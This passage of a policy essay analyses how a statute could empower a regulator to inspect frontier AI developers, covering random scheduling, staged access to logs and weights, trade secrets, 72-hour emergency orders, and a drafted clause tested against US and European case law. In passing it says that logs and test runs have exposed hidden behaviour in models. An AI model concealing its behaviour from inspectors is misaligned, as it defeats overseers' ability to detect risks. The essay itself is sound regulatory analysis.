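Critics fear that a government will use inspections against companies it dislikes. Sexton points out that the government treated Fable 5 very differently from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. The best protection is a neutral schedule, under which officials visit every covered developer equally often, on random dates. This would preserve surprise and prevent anyone from choosing a target. But officials would also need to follow up incidents and whistleblowers' reports between scheduled visits, as ARI proposes,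 and a hostile government could abuse that exception. Random scheduling also wouldn't control how thoroughly officials inspect each developer.

The statute can also let inspectors widen their access in stages and require them to give written reasons for each stage. Logs, training data and long test runs have exposed hidden behaviour, whereas tools for examining a model's internals have so far given mixed results. Inspectors could therefore start with records, interviews and test runs, and demand the model's weights only if they can explain which questions this work left unanswered.

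The statute should specify the kinds of access and leave the methods to the regulator. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law.

Staged access also reduces the danger of leaks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft by the same sponsors could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ARI would keep developers' filings on automated research largely confidential, hold them under strong security and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption would not protect them from a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors could examine the weights, the most valuable secret, on the developer's own machines to avoid holding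 a copy. The developer might then be able to watch the tests, which is why the European Commission may require it to switch off some logging. A sealed log that only a court could open would ease this conflict, though someone would have to build and guard it.

Limits on how officials use findings protect developers and encourage them to be frank. For example, a statute can forbid officials to use inspection records in tax disputes. Under ARI's proposal, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. Limits on use are hard to enforce because examiners who change jobs take their knowledge with them. ARI proposes rotating examiners and restricting moves between them and the companies they examine. This would probably help, but it would also make scarce specialists harder to recruit.

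Precompliance review protects a developer against excessive demands but delays the inspection. An inspector may wait weeks while a judge unfamiliar with training logs decides whether one is relevant.

None of these limits supplies skilled staff, although covering only a narrow class of developers lets a small team examine a larger share of them. ARI would have the government conduct every examination at first, because no healthy market in private verifiers exists, and bring in accredited firms later. Developers would pay those firms through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a firm's revenue could come from one developer. ARI expects the government to have the expertise for examinations but not the capacity to do enough of them. Its confidence about expertise seems optimistic given the salaries that developers pay. Private firms may not fill the shortage. According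 to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, so a regulator may have to keep growing to maintain the same standard.

Finally, the legislature can watch how officials use the power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress would receive every emergency order under the FRONTIER Act and a report on their use twice a year. For an inspection power, the reports should also count demands, refusals and unscheduled visits. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each part beforehand. The expiry date would force Congress to decide whether to keep the scheme, but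 deadlock could let a useful power lapse. Nine years is also a long time in a field where the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017.

### Why looking can go further than acting

An inspection usually leaves a developer free to keep operating, whereas an order to withdraw a model may cost it most of its revenue. A legislature can therefore let officials inspect without prior suspicion but require strong evidence before they issue such an order. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Officials cannot do that if they must prove a danger exists before they are allowed to look for it.

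The separation is imperfect, because officials can damage a company merely by announcing what they found. The statute should let a developer respond before officials publish a finding, unless the public needs an immediate warning.

If the power to act covers only listed risks, officials who learn of a serious danger outside the list will be tempted to stretch another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. The FRONTIER Act would leave this gap. Its verifiers would also accept a model's catastrophic risk if mitigation is adequate to ensure that the expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. That standard is difficult to apply to a hazard that an inspector has only just noticed and cannot yet explain, because nobody can estimate its probability.

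ARI's proposal closes most of this gap. If examiners found an imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's own safety framework addressed, they would have to report it immediately, and their finding could support an emergency order. A senior official would issue the order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during expedited court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

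The 72-hour deadline protects developers much better than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. It also leaves time for only one new run as long as GPT-6 Astra's typical attempt at Zero Energy, so officials must have most of their evidence before they act.

The emergency power would not cover dangers that are serious but not imminent. For example, a model that nudged millions of voters over a year might never create an emergency. A legislature may prefer this limit, because a power to correct a model's politics would be easy to abuse. It could still require inspectors to report such dangers, so that legislators can decide whether to pass a new law.

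### An illustrative clause

The wording below is an illustration, not a law or a bill. "The Agency" is the regulator.

1. The Agency may examine covered developers to detect and assess serious risks to public safety from the models they train, use or supply, including risks that neither this Act nor the Agency has identified.
2. A serious risk is a risk of death or serious injury to many people, or of lasting disruption to services on which the public depends.
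3. A covered developer is a company that, together with companies under common control, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year.
4. The Agency shall examine every covered developer once in each quarter, on a date it draws by lot. It may conduct an extra examination only if it gives the developer written reasons.
5. The Agency may demand test results, logs, training records, interviews with staff, and use of a model without its safeguards. It may demand source code or weights only if it explains in writing what it could not learn by other means.
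6. Each demand shall name the models, the kinds of records or access and the period it covers, and shall explain their relevance to line 1. It need not name a hazard or allege a breach.
7. A developer may object to a court within ten days and shall preserve the material meanwhile. No penalty accrues before the court rules. The Agency needs consent or a warrant to enter premises, except in an emergency.
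8. The Agency shall use what it learns only for this Act, but may give prosecutors evidence of serious crime. It shall protect trade secrets and examine weights on the developer's own machines.
9. The Agency may order a developer to restrict a model only on substantial evidence of an imminent serious risk. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the Agency applies to a court, and after 30 more days unless the court upholds it.
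10. The Agency shall report to the legislature each year on its demands, extra examinations, refusals and findings. This Act expires after nine years.

### Testing the clause

Lines 1 and 2 set a policy and a boundary, which the Supreme Court looked for in *Consumers' Research*. The reference to unidentified risks makes it hard for a developer to argue, as in *American Tobacco*, that Congress cannot have intended a search for the unexpected. "Many people" and "lasting disruption" are vague, but probably precise enough for a power to inspect. In Europe, the purpose alone would not satisfy the duty to give reasons for a particular demand, so officials would have to give those reasons under line 6.

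The spending threshold in line 3 should cause little trouble under either system. Courts generally accept that a legislature has to draw a line somewhere, even if that means treating a company that spent $999 million differently from one that spent slightly over $1 billion. The threshold also helps with proportionality, the European requirement that a measure be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim, because it spares companies less likely to pose the danger.

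The draw in line 4 supplies the neutral criteria that *Barlow's* requires for a warrant. It also removes most of the discretion over timing that the European Court of Human Rights criticised in *Italgomme*. The line's weak point is that it does not define what counts as a good reason for an extra examination. A drafter could allow one only after a reported incident, a credible complaint or an earlier examination that left a problem unresolved.

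The staged access in line 5 fits European law well, because judges there ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. American courts generally do not require the least intrusive search, but the stages would help the Agency show that a demand was reasonable. The clause is flawed under the European test because it does not protect customers' private conversations, which logs may contain. Line 5 should require the developer to remove customers' identities unless the Agency explains why it needs them.

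Line 6 meets the American *Morton Salt* test, which requires a demand to be within the Agency's authority, definite enough to obey and reasonably relevant. The Agency also avoids the problem that defeated the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the college accreditation case, because it does not have to describe a suspected violation. A European court would expect a specific explanation, as in *HeidelbergCement*. "We want every log because any log might reveal a risk" would probably fail, but a request for two months of monitoring alerts from one training programme would probably succeed if the Agency explained its choice.

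Line 7 provides the precompliance review that *Patel* requires. Because officials would normally enter with a warrant, the Agency would not have to prove that AI is a closely regulated industry. Line 7 gives developers more protection than the EU courts required in *Deutsche Bahn*, where they accepted full review after the inspection, so a European legislature could choose a faster procedure.

The secrecy rules in line 8 should prevent most claims that the government has taken a developer's property. The limit on use matches the European rule that inspectors must keep to their stated subject. The exception for serious crime is defensible if officials come across the evidence during a genuine examination and do not use examinations mainly to build prosecutions.

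Line 9 would raise the hardest questions about delegation, since it lets the Agency stop a company's business because of a danger that Congress never named. The explicit power to restrict a model addresses the major-questions objection, and the requirements of imminence and substantial evidence narrow the delegation. But the loose wording in line 2 matters more for orders than for inspection. A careful drafter would put a numerical threshold in the definition for orders, such as the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or serious injuries, and keep the looser wording for examinations. In Europe, the developer should also have a chance to respond before the order takes effect, unless that would defeat the order's purpose.

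Courts are unlikely to require the reports and expiry date in line 10, but both would help the Agency argue that the intrusion is proportionate, because they show that the legislature will check whether it remains necessary.

### A version that fails

An impatient legislature might prefer something shorter:

> The Agency may at any time require any developer to provide any information or access that the Agency considers to be in the public interest. A developer that does not comply at once shall pay $1 million a day.

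"Any developer" and "at any time" leave officials free to choose their targets, which raises the objections in *Barlow's* and *Italgomme*. "The Agency considers" lets the Agency judge its own demands, so a court has little basis for assessing their relevance or proportionality. The immediate fine conflicts with *Patel*. An American court might uphold "public interest" by reading it narrowly, but inspectors could then lose the authority to look for unfamiliar dangers.

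A list of hazards would not cure most of these faults. If the legislature replaced "in the public interest" with "relevant to biological weapons", officials could still pick one company, demand everything and fine it before a judge had heard the objection. The repair is to change the other words:

> The Agency may, on dates it draws by lot, require a covered developer to provide records or access reasonably relevant to detecting serious risks to public safety, including risks nobody has identified. The Agency must state in writing what it requires and why. A developer may object to a court within ten days, must preserve the material in the meantime, and owes no penalty until the court rules.

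This version would probably survive a general challenge in an American court. But it has no rules on model weights or trade secrets, so the first time an inspector demanded either, a judge would have to devise the limits that lines 5 and 8 of the longer clause supply.
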